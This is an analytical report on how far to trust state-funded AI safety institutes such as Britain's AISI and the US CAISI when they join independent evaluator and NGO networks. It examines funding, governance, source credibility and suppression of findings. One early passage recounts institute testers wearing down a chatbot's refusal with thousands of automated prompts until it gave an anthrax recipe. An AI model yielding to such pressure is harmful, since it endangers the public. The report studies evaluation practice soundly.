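# The credibility of state-funded AI safety institutes that also take part in independent evaluator and NGO networks

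## State-funded AI safety institutes and the networks they join

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and reports its findings to a government. Britain announced the first one in November 2023. The United States has its own, and The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed similar institutes. There are also testers outside government, many of them non-profits, that describe themselves as independent. Governments fund some of these testers' research, write guidance for them and invite them into consortia. These ties raise the question of how far to believe either group.

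In this report, a *state-funded institute* is a body that tests or studies AI models and gets most of its money from a government, whatever its legal form. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests an AI model or a developer's safety practices and is neither the developer nor its customer. An *independent network* is an association of evaluators or non-governmental organisations (NGOs) whose members present themselves as free of the interests they judge. An institute has a *dual role* when it is also a member, observer, host, funder or regular partner of such a network. A state-funded institute can itself be a third-party evaluator, because "third-party" refers only to its distance from the developer, and it can have that distance while being very close to the government.

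### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a test of an AI system. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Some also examine the safety procedures of the company that built the system.

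The New York Times watched four experts at the British institute test whether a chatbot's safeguards would hold under pressure. The experts asked for the ingredients of anthrax, and the chatbot declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute also tests capability by measuring how far a model gets with a hard task. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

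A developer can act on such results before release by making the model refuse certain requests from the general public, disclosing what the testers found, or holding the model back. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that comes before the decision to release.

The results are less informative than a reader might hope. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, thinks accuracy is getting worse because each step from a single model to a larger system to many interacting agents adds sources of variance. Outsiders also can't easily rerun the test.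 The newspaper withheld the name of the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe, for safety reasons, and the British institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on the evaluator's word, which makes the evaluator's identity and funding important.

### Why governments began to pay in 2023

Britain set up its AI safety institute partly at the prompting of AI developers. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He later told The New York Times that they spoke of accelerating abilities with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework,"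 he told the newspaper, saying that democratic institutions should do that job.

Sunak's argument is about the tester's independence from the company being tested. It leaves open how independent the tester should be from the government that funds it. That question was perhaps secondary in 2023, because many governments lacked the technical knowledge to check a developer's claims at all.

Demand for outside testers has since risen. At the White House in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR points out that these evaluators do not yet have a uniform set of rules for their work. They can receive public money in several ways. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four approaches to developing evaluations: a government does the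 work itself, a government works with a contractor, a third party works on a grant, or the AI company does the work directly. A non-profit can therefore do state-funded work without becoming part of the state, which is one reason the two groups of testers are hard to separate.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. On its website, AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial, with a mission to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states that its evaluations aim to measure capabilities that may pose risks. The institute also researches safeguards and works with Britain's national security agencies. It has no regulatory power, and The New York Times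 reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and built.

AISI was a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told peers more specifically that AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also houses 10 Downing Street and a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and unlock growth. AISI was already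 part of government, but it is now closer to the top and works alongside people whose job is to get more use out of the technology it tests.

Senior people at the UK's AI Security Institute have come from several of the fields it deals with. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute. Adam Beaumont, interim director when The New York Times visited, was previously a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

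The New York Times reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees. The institute says it has over 100 *technical* staff, which would make its total headcount somewhat larger.

Published figures for AISI's funding can be confusing because some are annual and others are four-year totals. DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66m for the financial year 2025/26 and £60m for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Those four years add up to the £240m that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported as the institute's share of a £2bn package for the government's AI plan. These figures are planned rather than actual spending. DSIT described all the figures in its table as a guide, kept some freedom to move funds between years and programmes, and said in a footnote that AISI's allocation would maintain current operations.

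The £360m figure in the press is harder to reconcile with official figures. The New York Times reports that the institute is backed by that amount of government money but does not specify the years. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120m, also without specifying a period. The match between £360m and the sum of £240m and £120m looks like a coincidence, because the newspaper printed its figure months before the Treasury's announcement. For a single year, the best official figure is £60m, plus whatever part of the £120m falls in that year.

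### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is also part of government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and standards.

The American institute is much smaller than the British one. The New York Times puts American funding at about $10m for 2026 and compares this with Britain's £360m, or about $480m, which is nearly fifty times as much. But the £360m cannot be one year's budget if the official plan is £60m a year. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £60m is about $80m, so the British institute's annual funding is roughly eight times that of the American one.

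### A network of governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not on the list, although both have institutes by The New York Times's count. The members are states and the EU, with no NGOs or private evaluators among them.

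Nobody is likely to mistake the Network for an independent one, but it matters here because it writes for third-party evaluators. It has turned to the science of evaluation, and it calls these evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. In 2026 its members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and the AI Security Institute (2026) reports that industry leaders and civil-society organisations gathered with them. The Network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators at the same time.

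Some of the advice is standard good practice. According to an account from the AI Security Institute, evaluators should include estimates of uncertainty, design tests with real-world use in mind, and consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them. Network members and the AI industry discussed other questions without settling them, including whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real-world harm. The answers to these technical questions will help decide whose evaluations count as good, so governments can influence independent evaluators without joining their associations.

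### A network that a government hosts

The NIST AI Consortium, which began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, brings companies, universities and NGOs together under a federal agency. The member list that NIST (2024) published in February of that year includes Deloitte, Databricks, Duke University and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It also includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Free Software Foundation, the Data & Society Research Institute, the Federation of American Scientists, the Future of Privacy Forum and FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research.

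What appears to be a later list from NIST no longer includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Free Software Foundation or Data & Society. Companies such as Databricks and DataRobot are also gone, while other companies have been added, and the Federation of American Scientists, the Future of Privacy Forum and FAR AI remain. These changes are not good grounds for concluding that civil society groups walked out or were purged.

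To join, an organisation sends NIST a letter of interest, and NIST decides whom to select. Selected participants then sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. If the law bars an organisation from signing one, NIST may choose to admit it under a separate agreement. NIST requires each organisation to name in its CRADA everyone who takes part, including those who help only informally or briefly.

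Joining NIST's Consortium ties an NGO more closely to the government than attending a public meeting does, because NIST picks the members, writes the terms and knows who takes part. But the arrangement is hard to misread, since the Consortium carries NIST's name and NIST publishes the member list. Anyone can check whether a given privacy group has joined.

### A network outside government

The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest to what people usually mean by an independent network of AI evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a network of third-party evaluators who work together on oversight standards, and states that Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs it. The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, and in September 2026 it published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies.

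Transluce does not list the Forum's members or its terms of entry in that description. The closest thing to a membership list is the launch programme in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The speakers came from Transluce, AVERI, METR and SecureBio (non-profits that test models for autonomous abilities and for biological risk respectively), the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and the University of Illinois. None came from a government AI institute. Speaking at the launch does not make a speaker's employer a member, so the programme can show only the group of organisations from which the Forum draws.

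One speaker, Conrad Stosz, had however recently run such an institute. The programme listed him as former acting director of CAISI, and NPR now lists him as head of governance at Transluce and chair of the Forum. This link between a state institute and an independent network consists of one man's experience and acquaintances, and it gives the US government no seat, vote or budget line in the Forum.

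Audiences judge an organisation partly by the networks it belongs to, and the Forum has been described in different ways. At the launch, Transluce described it as a group of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. NPR's reporter called it "an industry group". A reader who knew only the first description would draw a rather different conclusion about a body that joined the Forum than a reader who knew only the second.

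### The forms a dual role can take

Full membership ties an institute to a network most closely, because a member normally has a say in what the network publishes and shares the praise or blame for it. Government institutes are full members of the International Network, but that is a network of governments. There is no comparable case to report for an independent network, since Transluce names no state institute as a member of the Forum.

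An observer attends without a vote and is not responsible for the network's statements. The closest documented example in AI is the reverse case, in which civil-society organisations gathered alongside the Network's governments in Seoul. They could listen and give their views, but the guidance remained the governments' document.

A state institute that hosts a network has more power over it than one that only takes part. NIST chooses who enters its Consortium and sets the contract, so an NGO that joins has accepted the state's terms, even if it speaks freely afterwards.

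State institutes can give grants without joining a network, so an audience may overlook this funding. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that AISI leads a £5m fund for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. If an evaluator in an independent network won one of these grants, there would be state money in the network even though no state body had joined it. The fund's stated aims include public confidence in AI and its wider adoption, so the state has an interest in how people see the technology it is funding research on.

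When two organisations co-author a result, a reader who distrusts one may discount the work of both. AISI's closest comparable tie is a research agreement that expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind. DeepMind is a developer, and AISI has found safety gaps in models including DeepMind's Gemini. The partnership is therefore relevant to AISI's independence from industry, but it does not make AISI part of a network of evaluators.

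The loosest tie to a network is a signature given in a personal capacity. Everyone who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, signed this way, with affiliations listed only for identification. None of the leading signatories lists a current post at a state AI institute. Vinh Nguyen signed as a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and at least two people wrote "Personal Capacity" in place of an employer. That wording protects the employer from being accused of taking a side, but readers cannot tell from the letter who the employer is, which is a real loss if the letter is about independence.

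These ties can also overlap. FAR AI belongs to the government's Consortium, and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the Forum's letter. Such overlap is not improper and is hard to avoid in a small field. But because of it, the absence of a state institute from a network's member list is only weak evidence about the network's dealings with the state.

### Whose credibility is in question

*Credibility* is how far a reasonable audience should, or does, change its belief because of what a body reports. The two can differ, since people may distrust a sound report because of the organizations its author associates with, or trust a poor one because of the name of the institution that issued it.

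A state-funded institute that joins independent evaluator and NGO networks could lose or gain credibility. A developer with a bad result to explain might say that the institute has sided with campaigners, and a minister might wonder whether it still works for the government. But the institute might gain credibility if outside evaluators who could embarrass it are willing to put their names next to its own.

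A state institute's membership could also weaken the network's credibility. Members present themselves as independent of the interests they judge, and the Forum's letter describes this mainly as independence from AI companies. A state institute may easily meet that standard but still bring in another interest, because its government may want to promote AI, attract AI companies, or avoid a quarrel with an ally. Outsiders would then want to know whether the network could still publish a report that was unwelcome to that government.

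Joining a network of NGOs may affect AISI's credibility differently from the network's. AISI has never claimed to be independent of the British state, so readers learn nothing new about who funds it from its membership. But those same readers may have trusted the NGOs because no government was among them.

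## What makes an evaluator's report credible

A Macmillan textbook gives psychologists' usual definition of a credible source, which is one that its audience sees as both expert and trustworthy. Expertise is the ability to find out the truth, and trustworthiness is the willingness to report it. An evaluator may have excellent tests but keep quiet about a bad result, or be honest but lack the skill or access to find a dangerous flaw.

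*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment at Yale designed to isolate the effect of a source's name. Hovland and Weiss gave history students a booklet of four short articles and attributed the same text to either a trusted or a distrusted source. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% had rated trustworthy.

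The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The name on an article affected whether they accepted its position. Right after reading, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards that position when the name was trusted, against 6.6% when it was distrusted. The name had little effect on how well the students learned the facts, with 84.0% of quiz answers correct for trusted names and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

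Four weeks later, the gap had almost disappeared, because readers agreed less with the trusted sources and more with the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers remembered the argument but had stopped connecting it with its author. They expected the gap to return if someone reminded readers of the source. If they were right, distrust of an evaluator should matter most where its name stays attached to the finding.

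Hovland and Weiss's study was small, and its participants were students who had to read what they were given. The effect varied by topic and slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas. The study measured only trustworthiness, so its results don't show how much competence adds.

### Deserved and perceived credibility

The credibility an evaluator deserves depends on how it works, but readers may judge it to be more or less credible than that. The Yale experiment measured only perceived credibility, and found that it depends partly on whether readers like the conclusion. Students who already agreed with an article from a trusted source judged its conclusion justified in 71.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% among those who disagreed or had no opinion.

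An evaluator can improve its methods without becoming more trusted. In *Building Trust in NGOs*, Keating and Thrandardottir observe that most accountability schemes for NGOs combine transparency with punishment. They argue that this approach assumes a rational model of trust, in which people come to trust an organisation by learning about its character and interests, and they question whether trust works that way. Surveys can measure how much the public trusts state-funded testers, but how much trust those testers deserve is partly a question of logic.

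For longer than AI evaluators, NGOs have had to convince people who can't easily check their reports. *Beyond virtue* (2012), the opening chapter of Gourevitch, Lake and Stein's *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, notes that most people are far from the factory, election or aid project an NGO reports on, so they rely on the NGO's own account. They usually believe it because they think NGOs are virtuous. A reputation for virtue can stop being enough when an NGO grows into a large bureaucracy or its audience starts to suspect its motives.

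The chapter *Credibility and compromises* describes what NGOs do to make themselves credible. They set up autonomous governance to guard against conflicts of interest, disclose their finances, join communities of similar professional organisations, and make costly efforts that outsiders can see. For example, Rugmark, which certifies carpets as made without child labour, built schools because few customers could observe its effect on child labour at the looms.

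Some of these conditions are easier for state-funded institutes to meet than others. Autonomous governance is difficult for a body inside a government department, such as AISI. Financial openness is easier, and the British government publishes planned budgets for AISI. AISI makes a visible effort, at some risk to itself, when it publishes safety gaps in a model from Google DeepMind, with which it has a research agreement.

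A state institute that joined a network of evaluators would meet the condition about professional communities. The charity Islamic Relief offers a precedent. When Western governments worried after September 2001 that it might be channelling money to terrorists, it reformed its institutions to show that it followed the same practices as similar NGOs. Joining a network might help a state institute in the same way, provided that the other members have standards worth adopting.

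### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much a motive to hide or exaggerate findings should matter. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw. An evaluator finds a real flaw with probability *d* = 0.8 and raises a false alarm about a sound model with probability *f* = 0.05. It suppresses an adverse finding with probability *s* and issues a clean report instead. The values *d* and *f* describe the evaluator's competence, and *s* describes its trustworthiness.

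If *p* is the prior chance of a flaw, Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after a clean report:

*p*(1 − *d* + *ds*) / [*p*(1 − *d* + *ds*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f* + *fs*)]

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious flaw. The table includes two variations that I explain below.

| Evaluator | Clean reports (flawed models among them) | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Adverse reports (flawed models among them) | Chance of a flaw after an adverse report |
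|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes every finding | 800 (40) | 5% | 200 (160) | 80% |
| Suppresses half its adverse findings | 900 (120) | 13% | 100 (80) | 80% |
| Publishes a fifth of its clean findings as adverse | 640 (32) | 5% | 360 (168) | 47% |
| Publishes everything but finds only a fifth of flaws | 920 (160) | 17% | 80 (40) | 50% |

A clean report is less reassuring when the evaluator suppresses some of the flaws it finds. If it suppresses none (*s* = 0), a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%, but if it suppresses half (*s* = 0.5), the chance falls only to about 13%, because 80 flawed models that it caught also get clean reports.

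Suppressing some adverse findings does not weaken the adverse reports that an evaluator still publishes. Their strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evaluator issues an adverse report on a flawed model than on a sound one. The honest evaluator issues adverse reports on 80% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 16. Suppressing half of all adverse findings lowers these rates to 40% and 2.5%, so the ratio is still 16. A reader who suspects suppression therefore has reason to discount only the institute's favorable reports.

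A motive to exaggerate has the reverse effect, making an evaluator's adverse reports less credible. A government might like to see a bad report on a rival country's model, such as one from China's DeepSeek, whose models CAISI has evaluated. If an institute suppresses nothing but publishes a clean finding as adverse with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio of an adverse report falls to 3.5, and the chance of a flaw after such a report falls from 80% to about 47%. Its clean reports are still as reassuring as an honest evaluator's.

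With the same numbers, readers misjudge the risk when an institute's perceived credibility differs from the credibility it deserves. If they wrongly believe that an honest institute suppresses half its adverse findings, they will put the risk at 13% after a clean report, when they should put it at 5%. If they wrongly trust an institute that does suppress half, they will put the risk at 5% when they should put it at 13%, which is the more dangerous mistake.

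It is hard to tell from an institute's published record whether it reports honestly or suppresses adverse findings. The honest evaluator issues adverse reports on 20% of models and the suppressing one on 10%, but an honest evaluator would also issue them on 10% if only about 7% of models were flawed. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know what the institute found but did not publish.

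### Warnings from a reluctant source

In the example, a warning from a biased institute is exactly as informative as one from a neutral evaluator, but in other cases it can be more informative. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) models a rational decision-maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. It shows that under certain reasonable circumstances this person should practise "selective exposure", favouring advice from a source with a known leaning, even if that advice is neither cheaper nor more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

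A small change to the example shows why. Suppose an institute dislikes publishing bad news and finds it easier to withhold it when the evidence is weak, so it suppresses 80% of its false alarms but only 40% of its real findings. Out of 1,000 models, it publishes 96 correct warnings and 8 mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio rises to 48, and a model that receives a published warning has about a 92% chance of being flawed.

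A minister might delay a model's release only if she is at least 90% sure that the model has a serious flaw. A neutral evaluator's warning makes her only 80% sure, so nothing that evaluator reports will change her decision. A warning from the reluctant institute will, because it makes her at least 90% sure. However, a clean report from the reluctant institute reassures her less than one from the neutral evaluator, since it leaves the chance of a flaw at about 12%.

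This depends on readers knowing which way the institute leans. AISI now works alongside a taskforce whose job includes unlocking growth from AI, which suggests that it leans towards favourable reports on models the government wants people to use. A warning about such a model would be strong evidence because it would go against that leaning. AISI might lean the other way on a model from a geopolitical rival, so a warning about that model would deserve less weight, even if the staff ran identical tests.

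In the Yale experiment, distrusted sources persuaded fewer students than trusted sources did. This does not contradict Calvert, because Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources that could plausibly have argued either side. They therefore did not test what happens when a source speaks against its known interest.

Readers also have to weigh an evaluator's bias against its knowledge. The last row of the table describes an evaluator that publishes everything but finds only a fifth of serious flaws, perhaps because it has poor access to the model. After a clean report from this evaluator, the chance of a serious flaw is still 17%, compared with 13% after a clean report from the skilled institute that suppresses half its adverse findings. The skilled institute would have to suppress almost four in five adverse findings before its clean reports became as uninformative.

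Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a similar choice between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. In their model, a leader who consults both may drop the aligned adviser as the better-informed one becomes more biased, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. The leader replaces the better-informed adviser only if the bias rises further. Independence from government therefore does little to make up for an evaluator's inability to find flaws.

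### Two reports and one sponsor

How much a second evaluator's clean report adds to the first depends on who can stop publication. Suppose two evaluators each have *s* = 0.5, and their tests make mistakes independently. One clean report leaves the chance of a flaw at about 13%. A second lowers it to about 8.6% if the evaluators also decide independently what to suppress, but only to about 12% if one sponsor's decision silences both.

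The most serious risk that a state institute's dual role poses to a network is that readers come to believe the government can silence other members too. Suppose an NGO publishes everything and a state institute suppresses half its adverse findings. If the two are separate, clean reports from both lower the chance of a flaw to about 3%. If readers believe that the government can silence the NGO whenever it silences the institute, the same two reports leave their estimate at 12%. Membership in the same association doesn't give a government that power, but a grant that lets it veto the NGO's publications would, even if the institute had never joined the network.

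Evaluators' mistakes may also not be independent. Two evaluators that use the same methods may miss the same flaws, in which case the second report would be weaker evidence even if both were honest.

### The membership label as a club good

Readers who can't judge an evaluator directly may look at which networks it belongs to. Economists would treat a network's good reputation as a *club good*, meaning a benefit that members can share without using it up and that the club can deny to outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2003) used this idea to explain why firms join voluntary programmes when they could take the same steps alone. Membership lets them share the programme's reputation.

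van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, give the example of forest certification. A firm meets a standard, pays the costs of membership and gains the right to put a label on its products. Customers who will never see the forest may pay more because of the label. NGOs have similar arrangements, which Gugerty and Prakash, in *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits*, call accountability clubs. As Prakash and Gugerty (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, explain, nonprofits join these programmes to set themselves apart from those that do not take part.

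A label is informative only if poor performers find it hard to get. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, conclude that a voluntary programme must demand behaviour its audience values and have credible ways of checking on members after they join. They studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In the United States, joining reduced facilities' toxic emissions and the time they spent out of compliance with government rules. These are average effects, so the label did not guarantee that any particular facility was clean.

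People can learn very little about a company from a label that is easy to get, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme shows. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) describes how a company could join by sending a short letter that promised to reduce its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount. The EPA sent every company that joined the same certificate and did not check whether it kept its promise. For up to 40% of companies, the EPA could not quantify the promised reduction.

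About 1,300 facilities joined the EPA's 33/50 programme, while its more demanding Performance Track programme had only about 550. Coglianese and Nash argue that government-run clubs can achieve high growth or high standards but not both, because an agency takes a political risk when it rewards companies that it also regulates. The EPA helped to fund their research, which makes their low expectations of its voluntary programmes more persuasive, as Calvert's argument would suggest.

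A weak member makes a network's label less informative, though perhaps by less than one might expect. In a hypothetical network of ten evaluators, all as skilled as the one in the example, a clean report from an unnamed member leaves a 5% chance of a flaw if all ten publish everything. If one of them suppresses half its adverse findings, the chance rises to about 6%, and if five do, to about 9%. Readers who know which member wrote the report can do better by judging that member rather than the network's average.

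The damage is greater if one bad member makes readers trust the others less. Gugerty, Tremblay-Boire and Prakash (2016), in *Regulation by Reputation*, describe a "contamination problem" among nonprofits, in which one nonprofit's misconduct harms the reputations of responsible ones because outsiders cannot see how any of them operate. A scandal at a state institute could similarly make readers wonder what else the network had failed to check.

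Gugerty and colleagues also analysed 224 accountability clubs and found that older clubs, and those offering certification, were more likely to have strict monitoring and sanctions. Global clubs were less likely to have them than single-country clubs, so a new international network of AI evaluators should not expect readers to assume it polices its members. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, many nonprofit programmes seem unlikely to send a strong enough signal to separate good organisations from opportunistic ones. It raises the possibility that governments should do more to sponsor and host such programmes, so state involvement might sometimes strengthen a label.

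A skilled state institute would strengthen a network's label if the label certified competence. It would weaken a label that certified independence from governments, unless the network's entry rules directly addressed members' ties to government.

### The reputation trap

Caring about reputation can also make an evaluator's work worse. The political scientist Stephen Gent and colleagues called this the "reputation trap" in a 2015 model of NGO accountability. Donors cannot fully observe an NGO's work, so they use its reputation to decide whether to fund it. The NGO needs the money to survive, so it has a reason to favour work that protects its reputation over work that serves its long-term goals. Donors can make this problem worse by demanding more accountability.

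An evaluator could become too cautious about false alarms, which are embarrassing and easy for a developer to publicise. Suppose the honest evaluator in the example demands stronger evidence before it issues a warning. Its false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, but it finds only half of serious flaws. About 93% of its warnings are correct, up from 80%, so its reputation for accuracy improves. But it misses 100 of the 200 flawed models instead of 40, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 5% to about 11%.

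State-funded institutes and NGOs may both feel this pressure, but not equally. AISI has a planned budget for several years, so it should worry less about any single report than an NGO that depends on its next grant. The trap is also weaker if missed flaws come to light. Outside researchers can test a model once it is public, and an evaluator that cleared it may then have to explain what it missed. Reputation gives less protection when the flaw is hard to find after release or the evaluator never published its verdict.

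## Independence from ministers and from developers

Independence is always from a particular party and in a particular respect. A government-funded tester may have no obligations to OpenAI but still have to ask a minister which models to test. A non-profit may choose its own tests but lose access to a developer's models when the developer dislikes a report.

Ministers and developers can both pressure an evaluator through its funding, the appointment of its leaders, its choice of tests and its right to publish. The suppression rate *s* in the worked example covers only the last of these. An institute that publishes everything it finds can still mislead readers if somebody else decides what it tests for, because flaws outside those tests will go unreported.

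### Formal and actual independence

*Formal independence* is protection written into law or contracts, such as a fixed term for the director or a right to publish. *Actual independence* is how freely a body chooses its tests and publishes its findings in practice. Political scientists developed the distinction while studying regulators of markets such as telecoms and energy.

Fabrizio Gilardi (2002), in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, built an index of formal independence. It scores an agency from 0 to 1 on questions about the position of its head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its own finances and organisation, and its powers to regulate, then averages the scores. For example, a term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, while no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi found that regulators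 had more formal independence where governments most needed to convince investors that the rules would last.

Martino Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, asked whether such protections work. He studied 16 western European regulators and separately assessed their actual independence from politicians and from the firms they regulated. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and membership in European networks of regulators all mattered.

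Maggetti's result on networks suggests that membership can make a public body more independent of its own government. But these networks included only regulators, not NGOs, and 16 cases can't show whether membership made agencies independent or independent agencies were keener to join.

AISI would score near the bottom of Gilardi's index, although the comparison is imperfect because he designed the index for regulators. AISI is a unit inside a government department, and the prime minister could simply move it to another one in July 2026. If Maggetti is right, a low score does not settle how freely the institute works, so one has to look at what ministers and developers have done.

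### Money and appointments

AISI's budget comes from the government, so a developer can't end its work by cancelling a contract. But ministers could cut or redirect the money, and they have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a partnership in which a government team is trying out Extract, a Gemini-based tool that digitises old planning documents in 40 seconds each, compared with up to two hours by hand. The same partnership covers research with AISI, which tests Gemini. A developer may therefore have some influence with the ministers who set AISI's budget.

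Appointments tie the institute to both ministers and developers. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer while she advised the prime minister, which gave her direct access to him but made it harder to distinguish the institute's views from the government's. The New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has many former OpenAI and Google employees. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

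People who take a temporary post at an institute usually return to the industry afterwards. Staff who expect to return have some reason to avoid antagonising the industry, and that risk would remain even if nobody at the institute owned shares in a developer. I know of no published AISI result shown to have been softened for this reason.

### Who chooses the tests

The clearest case of a minister setting AISI's agenda is its change of name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* records him saying, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute".

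Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

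This changed the institute's work only in part. The AI Security Institute had already reported tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities in May 2024, nine months before it was renamed. It also kept studying some political questions, and in September 2025 it published research on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. But Kyle's criminal misuse team did affect what the institute published. Within about a year, it had published posts on AI-enabled crime, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and fraud.

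The renaming strained AISI's independence from ministers in choosing what to test. Kyle changed the agenda openly, and his letter contains no request to alter a finding. But if AISI publishes nothing about bias in a model, readers can no longer take that as a sign that the model is fair.

The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) cited AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry, warned that such systems carry security risks of their own. An institute that works closely with the armed forces may find it awkward to publish a warning about a system they want to use. This is a reason to watch for gaps in AISI's published work, though it is not evidence that AISI has withheld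 such a warning.

### Access by consent

AISI depends on developers mainly for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. In a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, likewise described AISI's tests before and after release as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2025).

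On the same day another minister, asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government has therefore chosen to leave the institute dependent on the companies' goodwill.

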